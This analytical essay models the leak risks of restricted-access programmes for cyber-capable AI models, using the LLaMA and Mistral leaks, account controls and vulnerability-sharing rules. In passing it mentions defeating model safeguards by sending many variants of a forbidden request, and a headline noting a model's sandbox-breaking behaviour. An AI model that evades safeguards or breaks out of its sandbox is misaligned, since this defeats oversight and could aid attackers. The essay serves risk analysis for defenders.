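It matters because a developer can close a stolen account but cannot take back a copied file. In 2023 and 2024, model files that Meta and the French company Mistral had given to selected recipients leaked onto the open internet. Anthropic now lets recipients use its strongest cyber models only through accounts. But the findings from those accounts are still easy to copy, so the harm from a leak also depends on how many findings each recipient sees, how many of the flaws are still unfixed, and how soon someone notices the leak.

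### How Meta lost control of LLaMA

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, on 24 February 2023. According to Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023), the company would approve researchers from universities, government, civil society and industry case by case, under a licence that ruled out commercial use. Applicants gave Meta an email address and could download the model once vetted, according to a New York Times article in the NZ Herald. Meta first released the model to 4,000 researchers outside the company, The New York Times (2023) reported. Within days, someone had posted it on the message board 4chan.

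According to the independent AI researcher shawwn (2023), the leaker accidentally left a working Meta download link among the posted files. Shawwn used it to download the models quickly and told everyone about it, and Meta shut it off within two hours. About 90 minutes later, he had put a full copy on another company's servers, from which he assumes thousands of people downloaded it. Meta could shut off the link because it led to Meta's own computers, but Meta had no such control over the copies.

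He also thought Meta could find the leaker by checking the leaked link against a list of the links it had sent out. That might have deterred later leakers, but it would not have recovered the files.

Meta tried to limit the leak but kept releasing its models. It told Reuters that it would continue giving approved researchers its tools because this let it "balance responsibility and openness" (Nellis, in *Meta will keep releasing AI tools despite leak claims*). On 20 March a firm acting for Meta (2023) asked the code-sharing site GitHub to remove shawwn's download program, and GitHub applied the request to a network of 403 code collections. Meta also asked the AI platform Hugging Face to take down a hosted copy, according to osanseviero's notice there, *Legal issue(s)*. In July, less than five months after announcing the first version, Meta (2023) released the next one, Llama 2, free for research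 and commercial use.

In a 2023 letter for the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law, US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley asked Meta whether it had considered keeping the model on its own systems and letting researchers use it there. They accepted that sharing the full model allows kinds of research that a hosted one does not. But they argued that a company can update and control a hosted model when people abuse it, while a released one stays available to criminals permanently.

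### The Mistral leak

Around 28 January 2024, a user called "Miqu Dev" posted a language model on Hugging Face, and a link appeared on 4chan the same day. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, soon confirmed that the model was Mistral's. VentureBeat quotes him as blaming an "over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers". Mensch said it was an old model made for "a few selected customers". The Decoder reported that it still matched or beat Mistral's best openly released model in most early tests.

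The leaked copy carried a watermark, a hidden mark that can help identify a file's origin. It was also quantised, meaning compressed to run on weaker computers, and another user soon published a version that undid the compression. Mistral does not appear to have demanded that Hugging Face remove the file. Mensch suggested in a comment under it that the poster "might consider attribution".

One pool had 4,000 people and the other a few companies, and both leaked. Both cases are known only because they leaked, so they do not show that pool size is irrelevant. A fair comparison would need to include other models that developers shared as files, such as OPT-175B, which Meta (2022) had given to 668 organisations and other bodies in 49 countries by July 2022.

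The LLaMA leak suggests that recipients' attitudes matter. At Grimes's highest rate, a group of 4,000 people would have only a 2 per cent chance of leaking something within a week. LLaMA's recipients may have been less discreet than his insiders because many people in the field wanted such models to be open. Shawwn called the leak very fortunate for the world, and Mensch's description suggests that the customer's employee acted more from enthusiasm than greed. A security engineer with a tool for breaking into computers would probably be more careful, but one enthusiast is enough to release a file.

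### What a developer can do with an account

Recipients of Mythos Preview never received the model file. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* lists only hosted services through which participants could use it. Recipients of its successors did not receive the file either. On 1 December, unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026) reported that Mythos 5.2 had become available to approved US public bodies in Amazon's separate cloud for government work. Each additional host may add a place where the file could be stolen, but adding a recipient on an existing host does not.

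A developer that hosts its model can cut off access quickly. The June order to cut off foreign users reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm, and the company announced the shutdown of Mythos 5 and Fable 5 the same day. Meta could not have shut down LLaMA a week after its release, because other people already held copies.

A developer can also limit what an account can do. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) describes how Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5.5 on simulated multistage cyberattacks with the safeguards set for different levels of access. For an ordinary user, the safeguards stopped all 50 attempts at the first prompt. With Defense Access, the lowest approved level, they blocked 46 attempts at some point and the other four succeeded. With Red Team Access, they blocked none, and the model completed 34. A thief would therefore gain much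 more from a Red Team Access account than from a Defense Access account.

Finally, a developer can keep records. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* requires the company or its cloud partners to keep prompts and outputs from Mythos-class models for 30 days, because some attacks become visible only across many requests, such as when someone sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request until one gets through. Some customers with an older no-storage agreement are exempt for now. Anthropic plans to monitor such customers automatically while their records stay on infrastructure the customers control. This protects their privacy, but an intruder who took over that infrastructure might also reach the records.

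None of these controls can get back what a thief has already taken out of an account. A list of flaws is useful without the model that found them. Someone can also transfer some of Claude's ability to another model by training it on Claude's answers, which Anthropic calls illicit distillation (Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026)).

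### One share of the findings, or all of them

A developer that cannot call findings back can still limit how many each recipient holds. Suppose a programme has 100 recipients and 1,000 findings, ten in each recipient's software. Recipients could see only the ten findings in their own software, or all the findings could go into a shared database that every recipient can read. The number of leaks is the same under both rules.

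| Recipients that leak | Findings exposed if each sees only its own | Findings exposed if all are pooled |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 20 | 1,000 |
| 5 | 50 | 1,000 |

If each recipient leaks at an illustrative rate of 1 per cent a year, the chance of at least one leak in a year is 63 per cent under either rule. But the expected number of exposed findings is about 10 if recipients see only their own, and about 630 if they see everything. To reduce 630 to 10 while still showing every recipient everything, the developer would have to cut the leak rate by more than 98 per cent.

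The rule also changes how adding recipients affects the expected number of leaked findings. If the developer doubles the pool to 200 recipients but the number of findings stays at 1,000, each recipient sees five. The expected number of leaks doubles, but each leak exposes half as many findings, so the expected total stays at about 10. With a shared database, the expected total rises from about 630 to about 860.

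Real programmes fall between the two rules, because several recipients may use the same faulty component. If each of 1,000 findings has to go to five of the 100 recipients, the average recipient holds 50 findings and would expose all of them in a leak. In general, a leak from one recipient exposes on average the total number of findings multiplied by the share of recipients who see each one.

Recipients also hold unequal shares of the findings. By late May, Cloudflare had found about 400 serious flaws in its own systems with Mythos Preview, while all the partners together had found more than ten thousand, according to Anthropic. If none of these had been fixed, a thief who copied Cloudflare's list would have obtained less than 4 per cent of the total, compared with less than 0.2 per cent from a small partner with 20 serious flaws.

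AI may be concentrating findings among fewer people within each recipient. According to unwire.hk, the consultancy Booz Allen told Anthropic that one analyst with Mythos Preview had reviewed eight working systems, spread over 138 codebases, in 12 days. Such a review used to take a larger team several months. Fewer people can now leak the results, but one analyst's laptop may hold findings that used to be spread across a team.

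The main argument for pooling findings is that weaknesses that seem minor alone can let an attacker in when combined. Anthropic warns that checking services one by one can miss them, according to unwire.hk. If a hospital-records company and the maker of its login software each see only their own flaws, neither may notice a dangerous combination. A developer could have a few people look across both sets of findings and tell each company only what it has to fix. Those people would then need much better protection than anyone else in the programme.

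Splitting up findings doesn't help when leaks share a cause, such as a break-in at one supplier that stores all 100 recipients' copies. The rule also covers only the findings, not the tool. Someone with a stolen Red Team account can search for new flaws in any open-source code. The restricted scanner works only on code the customer owns, so someone who steals an account for it can scan only the victim's code.

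### How harm fades, and what remains

A leaked finding loses value as fixes reach users. Maintainers took two weeks on average to write a patch, and Verizon's median time for a complete fix was 43 days, which together make about two months. If fixes close half of the remaining flaws every two months and the programme adds no new ones, a thief who could steal 1,000 open flaws from the shared database on the first day would get 125 after six months and about 16 after a year.

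This may be too optimistic, because it leaves out the time a finding waits before anyone starts work on it. The flaws that remain after a year are also unlikely to be a random selection, since many will be in abandoned programs or in equipment that owners seldom update, such as old routers.

A leak also matters less once attackers can find the same flaws themselves. Anthropic estimated in June 2026 that rivals would match Mythos Preview within six to twelve months, or between December 2026 and June 2027. If every date in that period is equally likely, a thief who copied the model in June would have had it for an average of nine months before rivals matched it. That lead would have fallen to six months for a copy made in September and three months for one made in December.

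Some evidence suggests that rival models are catching up. An unnamed security firm told Anthropic that one in six of the confirmed flaws Mythos 5.2 found were missed by every other leading model the firm had tested. At least one of those models therefore found each of the other flaws. If the same held for the 125 flaws still open after six months, a leak would reveal only about 21 that an attacker could not have found with another leading model. But the attacker would need that model without its safeguards, and a leaked list would still save them the search.

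As rival models spread, a leak adds less harm because attackers depend on it less. But the unpatched flaws themselves become more dangerous because more people can find them, so a developer should not treat a long list of open flaws as safe to lose.

Access to a model also keeps its value when the developer improves the model. According to Help Net Security, a Mozilla engineer said that Mythos 5.2 found roughly twice as much as Mythos 5.1 in comparable searches of Firefox. A stolen account may give the thief the next version too, if the developer upgrades accounts without checking them again, whereas a stolen file doesn't improve.

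Tools lose value more slowly than findings, because a patch fixes one flaw but doesn't stop a tool from being used to find others. A thief can also pair a stolen scanning tool with each better model that comes out. Anyone with a copy of a model file can keep using it to find flaws in new software, although defenders with newer models may find the same flaws first.

### The time until someone notices

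The harm from a stolen account grows every day until someone closes the account. Suppose a thief uses one to find 20 new flaws a day. This number is invented, but Cloudflare's whole team found about 2,000 flaws of all kinds in roughly its first month, or more than 60 a day.

| Account closed after | New findings in the thief's hands |
|---|---|
| 2 days | 40 |
| 7 days | 140 |
| 14 days | 280 |
| 50 days | 1,000 |
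| 90 days | 1,800 |

Outsiders had reportedly been using Mythos Preview for about two weeks when the story came out in April. In this example, losing an account for a weekend does far less damage than losing the shared database of 1,000 findings, but losing the account for three months does more damage than losing the database.

The expected yearly harm from stolen accounts is the number of thefts a year multiplied by the number of findings a thief obtains per day and the average number of days until the account closes. If each of 200 recipients loses an account once in a hundred years on average, there are two thefts a year. If a thief obtains 20 findings a day and the developer takes 14 days to close a stolen account, thieves obtain 560 findings a year. Closing stolen accounts in seven days would halve the harm, as would removing 100 of the recipients. Closing accounts faster leaves the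 chance of at least one theft in a year at 86 per cent, while removing the recipients lowers it to 63 per cent, so a developer that looked only at that chance would see no benefit in closing accounts faster.

A thief is hard to notice because defenders also search for flaws and, at the higher levels of access, write exploits. A higher bill might expose some thieves. Mythos 5.2 costs $40 per million output tokens, so a thief who generated a billion tokens would add $40,000 to the victim's bill. A small foundation would notice that immediately, but an organization that uses hundreds of billions of tokens a month might not.

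A patient thief could also avoid setting off any alarm by taking one finding a day, though he would need 280 days to collect what the faster thief gets in 14. Weekly key changes would stop him if he had only copied a key, but not if he controlled the computer that receives new keys. Records of prompts and outputs are kept for only 30 days, so if the developer discovers the theft on day 100, those from the first 70 days are gone unless the monitoring system flagged them, and nobody can tell the affected companies exactly which flaws the thief knows about.

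Early detection helps with copied findings too, even though nobody can take the copies back. A developer that learns of the theft on the first day can tell maintainers which flaws to fix first and publish temporary protections. If it finds out after three months, the thief has already had that time to exploit the flaws.

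## When does adding another recipient do more good than harm?

Adding a recipient is worthwhile when the repairs it makes outweigh the harm it adds through leaks. In a simple model with invented numbers, a programme of 50 recipients loses value if it grows to 100 but gains a lot if it grows to 400. This result depends on the first leak doing nearly all the harm. If every leak does as much harm as the first, growing beyond 50 never does more good than harm unless the developer also makes leaks rarer or less damaging.

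### Benefit and harm in one formula

If D is the harm done by the first leak, and n, r and T are the number of recipients, the leak rate and the time as before, then:

net value = benefit of n recipients − D × (1 − exp(−nrT))

Suppose the first 50 recipients make the most widely used software, and each one's repairs are worth 1 unit. Each later recipient's repairs are worth 0.3 units because fewer people use its software. The first leak does 100 units of harm, and rT is 0.005, which is a leak rate of 1 per cent a year for half a year.

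The last column of the table uses a harsher assumption, that every leak does another 100 units of harm. Expected harm is then D × nrT, so each recipient adds 0.5 units.

| Recipients | Benefit | Chance of at least one leak | Net value if only the first leak does harm | Net value if every leak does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 22% | 27.9 | 25 |
| 100 | 65 | 39% | 25.7 | 15 |
| 120 | 71 | 45% | 25.9 | 11 |
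| 160 | 83 | 55% | 27.9 | 3 |
| 200 | 95 | 63% | 31.8 | −5 |
| 400 | 155 | 86% | 68.5 | −45 |

If harm comes only from the first leak, net value falls to a low of 25.6 at about 102 recipients and returns to its 50-recipient level at about 160. The 51st recipient adds 0.3 units of benefit and 0.39 of expected harm. The 400th also adds 0.3 of benefit but less than 0.07 of harm, because by then a leak will probably happen anyway. A modest expansion can therefore be worse than either staying small or expanding widely, although the wide expansion does well only because the people running it have largely given up on preventing a leak.

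If every leak matters, each recipient after the 50th reduces the programme's net benefit by 0.2 units, and a programme with more than 175 recipients does more harm than good.

### How much depends on the invented numbers?

If the first leak does less than about 77 units of harm, the dip disappears, because adding the 51st recipient already does more good than harm. If the first leak does 200 units of harm, a programme needs about 520 recipients to do better than one with 50.

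Including many recipients also makes sense only if the later ones are still useful. If each recipient after the 200th is worth only 0.1, the programme has a net value of 28.5 with 400 recipients, which is barely more than with 50 and less than the 31.8 it would have with 200.

Glasswing's results give some evidence of how useful later recipients are. The 129,000 flaws that its partners verified between April and July came from only 33 organisations, or about 3,900 each, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti*. If the true total is five times as high, as Anthropic believes, the other 170 or so members found about 3,100 each. On that estimate, a later recipient would be worth closer to 0.8 than 0.3, and adding recipients would do more good than harm in both versions of the model.

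However, this is Anthropic's estimate of its own programme, and it counts flaws rather than the harm that fixing them prevents. A flaw in an operating system can endanger far more people than one in a regional bank's payment software. Punto Informatico also reports just over 9,300 released patches, against more than 135,000 flaws found by the partners and Anthropic together. The share of flaws fixed may be higher than this, since a company can repair its own online service without releasing a patch. But a recipient that finds thousands of flaws and fixes few of them adds little benefit, and its long list of unfixed flaws could leak.

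A recipient can also help by checking findings. A joint report by ENISA and the EU institutions' computer emergency team describes a review of 27 software projects that used several AI models. OpenAI says maintainers assessed 88 of the potential flaws and confirmed 95 per cent of them. One agency that sends maintainers accurate reports could be more useful than several companies that send unchecked ones.

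### When a second leak matters

The two versions of the model are extremes. If each later leak does a fraction f of the first one's harm, then:

expected harm = D × [(1 − exp(−nrT)) + f × (nrT − (1 − exp(−nrT)))]

The second part of the formula is the expected number of leaks after the first. With 400 recipients, the expected total for the half-year is two leaks, made up of 0.86 first leaks and 1.14 later ones. A programme of that size does better than one with 50 recipients if f is below about 0.37. If f is 0.5, the larger programme needs more than 800 recipients to do better, and if f is 0.6 or more, no larger programme does better than one with 50.

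A second leak of the same finding adds little harm if the first one made it public. It matters more if each leak reaches different attackers. For example, a foreign intelligence service might steal a finding and use it only against a few embassies. If a ransomware gang gets the same finding a month later and attacks hundreds of hospitals, the second leak could do more harm than the first.

It also matters when recipients hold different findings. Showing each recipient only the flaws in its own code therefore raises f, even though it limits the harm of each leak.

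Finally, a later leak may involve a better model. In November OpenAI called GPT-6 Cyber "a major step up" from the model it had given approved users in August, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026). A thief who lost access to a stolen account in September would have good reason to steal another to get the newer model. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt's *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access* cites a UK government assessment that AI cyber capabilities are doubling every four months. At that rate, a leak late in even a six-month programme could be much more serious than an early one.

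So f is probably closer to 1 than to 0 for an early-access programme that keeps searching for new flaws. The optimistic version of the model suits a single finding that everybody shares.

The optimistic version also assumes that the programme continues after a leak. Shutting it down instead would prevent later leaks but also stop the benefits. If benefits build up evenly over the half-year, the net value is then 22.1 with 50 recipients and −19.5 with 400. A large programme loses more because its first leak tends to come sooner and interrupts more repair work. This is a reason to prepare ways to suspend one recipient without cutting off everyone.

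### The case for a small group

In April, the White House objected to Glasswing's growth from about 50 organisations to 120. It could point to a dangerous model and a very recent security failure. The Next Web reported that Mythos Preview had been the first model to complete a 32-step simulated attack on a company network. If a leak of such a model would do enormous harm, D is high and a small pool is safer. With the invented numbers, the expansion would have lowered the programme's net value from 27.9 to 25.9, but this match with the White House's position is a coincidence and doesn't show that the White House was right.

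Limited computing power could reduce the benefit of adding recipients. According to The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits*, David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, and other officials believed that Anthropic had less capacity than its competitors, and new capacity from its deals with Amazon, Google and Broadcom would take time to arrive. If newcomers only took computing time from existing members, the total benefit in the model would stay at 50, and a pool of 120 would have a net value of only 4.9. Anthropic denied having a shortage, and outsiders cannot check this.

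Research on older information-sharing groups offers another argument for keeping groups small. Sedenberg and Dempsey (2018), in *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Governance Structures*, interviewed 16 security practitioners and experts. They found that members of larger groups share less information, and that what they share is less sensitive. One interviewee said that as a group grows, members may no longer know who receives their information, and there may be more leaks, both accidental and intentional.

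The US financial industry's body for sharing security information had 7,000 members by October 2017. In 2016, eight of the largest American banks reportedly formed their own group, one of a couple of dozen subgroups within or linked to the larger body. A developer could expect similar groups to form in a large programme. If the biggest members stop telling the others what they have learned, each newcomer gets less from joining, and the benefit per recipient falls as the pool grows.

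This is suggestive evidence, but the groups in the study mostly shared traces of attacks, such as suspicious file names and internet addresses, which are less dangerous than unpatched flaws. Sixteen interviews also can't show how quickly trust declines with size. There doesn't seem to be a published formula for the best size of such a group either. Game theorists have studied the related problem of whether organisations will share at all. *Shall we collaborate?* (2016) models attacks that spread between interdependent organisations. Sharing can limit the damage, but it also reduces members' privacy and encourages others to benefit without contributing. The model in this section leaves out those incentives, because an AI developer can decide for itself who gets access.

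### The case for growing in steps

Anthropic wants to reach far more defenders eventually, but in June it said that it lacked safeguards strong and precise enough to release a model like Mythos Preview to everyone, and that it knew of no other developer that had them. It chose to admit more infrastructure providers, open-source maintainers and safety testers in stages while it worked on the safeguards.

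Adding recipients in stages makes sense if leaks become less harmful over time. In the version of the model where every leak matters, the 51st recipient becomes worth adding once the harm per leak falls below 60. If rival AI models reduced that harm evenly from 100 to zero over nine months, it would fall below 60 in less than four months. The benefit of early access would also fall if defenders could buy a rival's model, but many flaws would still need fixing.

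Growing in steps also gives a developer time to correct mistakes, such as admission checks that applicants can pass without having good security, but it reveals little about the leak rate. If only the first leak matters, a developer that grows in steps also has to pass through the dip, where adding recipients does more harm than good. It might stop at 100 recipients because the last 50 seemed to do more harm than good, even though 400 would have been much better than 50.

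### The case for verifying many users

OpenAI admits many more users but limits what the model will do for most of them, which reduces the harm of a leak rather than the number of recipients. In May, OpenAI said it expected to broaden access as it got better at verifying identities, approving particular uses and detecting misuse.

Suppose a programme gives 50 recipients full access and another 350 a restricted model. The restricted model is worth 0.2 units to each of them, and a leaked account does 20 units of harm. Even if every leak does that much harm, each restricted recipient adds only 0.1 units of expected harm, for a net gain of 0.1. The programme's net value is then 60, compared with 25 for the first 50 alone and −45 if all 400 had full access.

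Restrictions can also take away much of the benefit. According to The Vanguard USA, some security researchers complain that the limits in Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's tier for defenders, put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open models with the safeguards removed. If the restricted model were worth less than 0.1 to each recipient, admitting the 350 would do more harm than good.

Another advantage of OpenAI's approach is that some recipients can protect people who have no access. OpenAI works with several companies that run large networks because they can filter likely attacks while software makers prepare patches. One such recipient could be worth far more than 0.3, even if it joins late.

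### What exclusion costs

In the model, excluding an organisation means the programme misses a benefit. The consequences can be worse for the organisation itself, because attackers will eventually get similar tools whether or not it has them. *Beyond Glasswing* (Ee and Kraprayoon, 2026) estimates from past trends that open models are about eight months behind the best ones. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt put Chinese models three to seven months behind American ones. An organisation that is still excluded when attackers get similar tools loses most or all of the head start.

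Hospitals are an example of what Ee and Kraprayoon call "trailing-edge" organisations, which run essential systems but chronically underinvest in security. Many have got by with weak security partly because skilled attackers were scarce and had more attractive targets. If AI makes attacks easy, that protection may disappear quickly.

Giving every hospital an account would not solve this. Hospitals need their systems running at all hours, and an untested patch can break them. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt argue that hospitals and utilities need help deciding which flaws to fix first and protecting equipment they cannot patch. They also note that Mythos costs about 25 times as much to run as smaller models. A hospital might therefore find many flaws but fix few of them, leaving a list of unfixed flaws that would be useful to attackers if stolen.

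A hospital could gain more from tools that someone else has tested than from becoming a recipient itself. Ee and Kraprayoon report that one US government programme is spending over $40 million on automated detection and patching for hospitals, and that one of its teams is building simulated hospitals to test the tools in. A hospital that buys such a tool gets much of the protection without becoming a recipient, but it has to wait for the tool, possibly until after attackers have caught up.

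Small vendors have a different problem, because often nobody else can repair their products. Sedenberg and Dempsey found that company-run sharing groups seem to cater to larger, more established firms and may leave small ones to find other help. Jaya Baloo, chief operating officer of the security company Aisle, argues in Help Net Security's *Who pays when you gate cyber-capable AI models?* that restricting AI models can also widen the gap between well-resourced organisations and everyone else. If a small vendor makes a component that hundreds of hospitals use, excluding that vendor leaves all of the hospitals exposed.

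The larger programmes have become easier for such firms to join. Smaller security firms can now apply for Anthropic's Defense Access, and so can security teams at any business that protect systems their employer owns or maintains. But a company with four programmers and no security team may struggle to meet the conditions or find the time to apply.

Anthropic says volunteer maintainers can also apply. But many of them need time more than access. A volunteer who already has 200 unread reports might benefit more from a paid colleague than from a model that produces another 200. According to its Glasswing page, Anthropic initially promised participants up to $100 million in model credits and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations. OpenAI offers selected maintainers credits for its coding tools, partly to reduce their reviewing work.

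A developer can also do the work itself. According to The Vanguard USA, TechCrunch reported that OpenAI had spent $1.2 million searching the Linux kernel and preparing patches for 948 potential issues. That is under $1,300 per issue, without giving any kernel maintainer an account. The maintainers still receive the findings and have to review the patches, but nobody can steal the model through them.

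Whole countries can be left out too. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) describes fears of a global gap between the few governments with access and the rest. A hospital in an excluded country still benefits when Microsoft or Cisco fixes flaws in their products, but it gets no such help with a patient-records system written by a local company.

These costs explain why many policy papers favour wider use. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) warns that without AI-enabled defences, critical infrastructure would face automated attacks on a scale human defenders cannot handle. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* calls for widespread, safe deployment, combining trusted access with better ways of prioritising and fixing flaws. Both make a good case for getting defensive tools to more organisations, but a weaker one for giving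 each of those organisations its own account on the most capable model.

### What shorter notice does

Telling recipients about a flaw later can reduce exposure far more than most changes to who is on the list. Cutting notice from two weeks to six hours reduces exposure 56-fold, while cutting it to five days reduces exposure 2.8-fold.

Suppose 100 security companies get a warning before each of 12 monthly patch releases, and each company has a 1 per cent chance of leaking for every year it spends holding unpublished findings.

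| Notice before each release | Time holding findings, per company per year | Total exposure, in recipient-years | Chance of a leak in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | 168 days | 46 | 37% |
| Five days | 60 days | 16 | 15% |
| 24 hours | 12 days | 3.3 | 3% |
| Six hours | 3 days | 0.8 | 0.8% |

With six hours' notice, the programme could have 5,600 members for the same exposure as 100 members with two weeks' notice.

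Cutting the notice from two weeks to six hours may reduce leaks less than 56-fold, because some mistakes happen when a company receives a warning, however long it then keeps the secret. If one warning in 100,000 goes straight to the wrong person, 1,200 warnings a year add 0.012 expected leaks a year at any length of notice. The shorter notice then reduces expected leaks about 23-fold.

Shorter notice can also remove the benefit for companies that need the time to write a patch. Microsoft bases the length of notice on what partners can do with it, and gives five days only to experienced partners that have deployed protections effectively and share what they learn about attacks. Incident responders that don't meet the programme's criteria can still get some help without adding to the risk of a leak, through a separate scheme that gives them lists of malicious web addresses and known Microsoft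 files but no early guidance.

The same calculation applies to accounts. An article in War on the Rocks suggests emergency access for qualified defenders during a major incident, with verification and logs. If a developer vetted 150 organisations in advance but switched on their accounts for only two weeks, this would add 5.8 recipient-years of exposure, compared with 75 if the accounts stayed on for six months. Emergency accounts would help defenders respond to an attack already under way, but not with the months of finding and fixing vulnerabilities that might prevent one.

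### A fourfold expansion at the same risk

A developer can combine shorter notice with stricter admission rules and stronger log-in security. Suppose a programme sends findings to 50 recipients two weeks before each monthly release, and each recipient leaks at a rate of 1 per cent per year of holding findings. The developer wants to admit 150 more recipients without raising the chance of a leak.

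| Change, each added to the one before | Recipients | Notice | Leak rate per recipient-year | Expected leaks a year | Chance of a leak in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 50 | 14 days | 1% | 0.23 | 21% |
| Fourfold growth | 200 | 14 days | 1% | 0.92 | 60% |
| Shorter notice | 200 | 7 days | 1% | 0.46 | 37% |
| Stricter entry | 200 | 7 days | 0.75% | 0.35 | 29% |
| Stronger log-ins | 200 | 7 days | 0.5% | 0.23 | 21% |

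No single change in the table is extreme. Stricter entry could achieve its share if a tenth of applicants were weak, the weak ones had a leak rate of 5.5 per cent and the others 0.5 per cent, and the developer turned away half of the weak ones. The developer would also have to apply the same standard to the original 50.

Reducing the leak rate by a third would be harder with the new log-ins. If stolen credentials caused 38 per cent of leaks, the same share as in Verizon's data on how intruders get in, the log-ins would have to stop almost nine in ten of those leaks. They may not stop that many, because a thief who controls an employee's computer can wait until the employee has logged in.

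If the log-ins prevented only half of the credential thefts, the rate would fall to about 0.61 per cent, and the chance of a leak would be 24 per cent. To get back to 21 per cent, the developer could shorten the notice to just under six days or admit 165 recipients instead of 200.

AI developers could also limit exposure by adapting Microsoft's rules for its partners. Those partners must report ten days after each release and again after 30 days, when they list the flaws for which they built protections. Microsoft can suspend or expel partners that don't meet the programme's minimum aims. An AI developer could similarly ask recipients how many flaws they have fixed and close the accounts of those that have fixed none. That would reduce the risk of leaks with little loss of benefit, although recipients might exaggerate their results to keep access.

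Making leaks rarer can also change whether another recipient is worth admitting in the earlier model. Halving both the time and the leak rate reduces rT from 0.005 to 0.00125. Even if every leak does 100 units of fresh harm, each recipient then adds 0.125 units of expected harm instead of 0.5, so a newcomer who brings 0.3 units of benefit is worth admitting. A programme with 200 recipients would have a net value of 70 instead of −5. The benefit of each newcomer could fall by more than half, for example because shorter notice leaves less time for repairs, before admitting it did more harm than good.

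If the developer admits the 150 newcomers before introducing the stronger log-ins, expected leaks are 0.35 a year until the log-ins are in place, instead of 0.23. Anthropic opened Defense Access in October but doesn't require phishing-resistant log-ins there until 15 December, so newcomers could use the programme for up to ten weeks without one of its main protections against stolen accounts.
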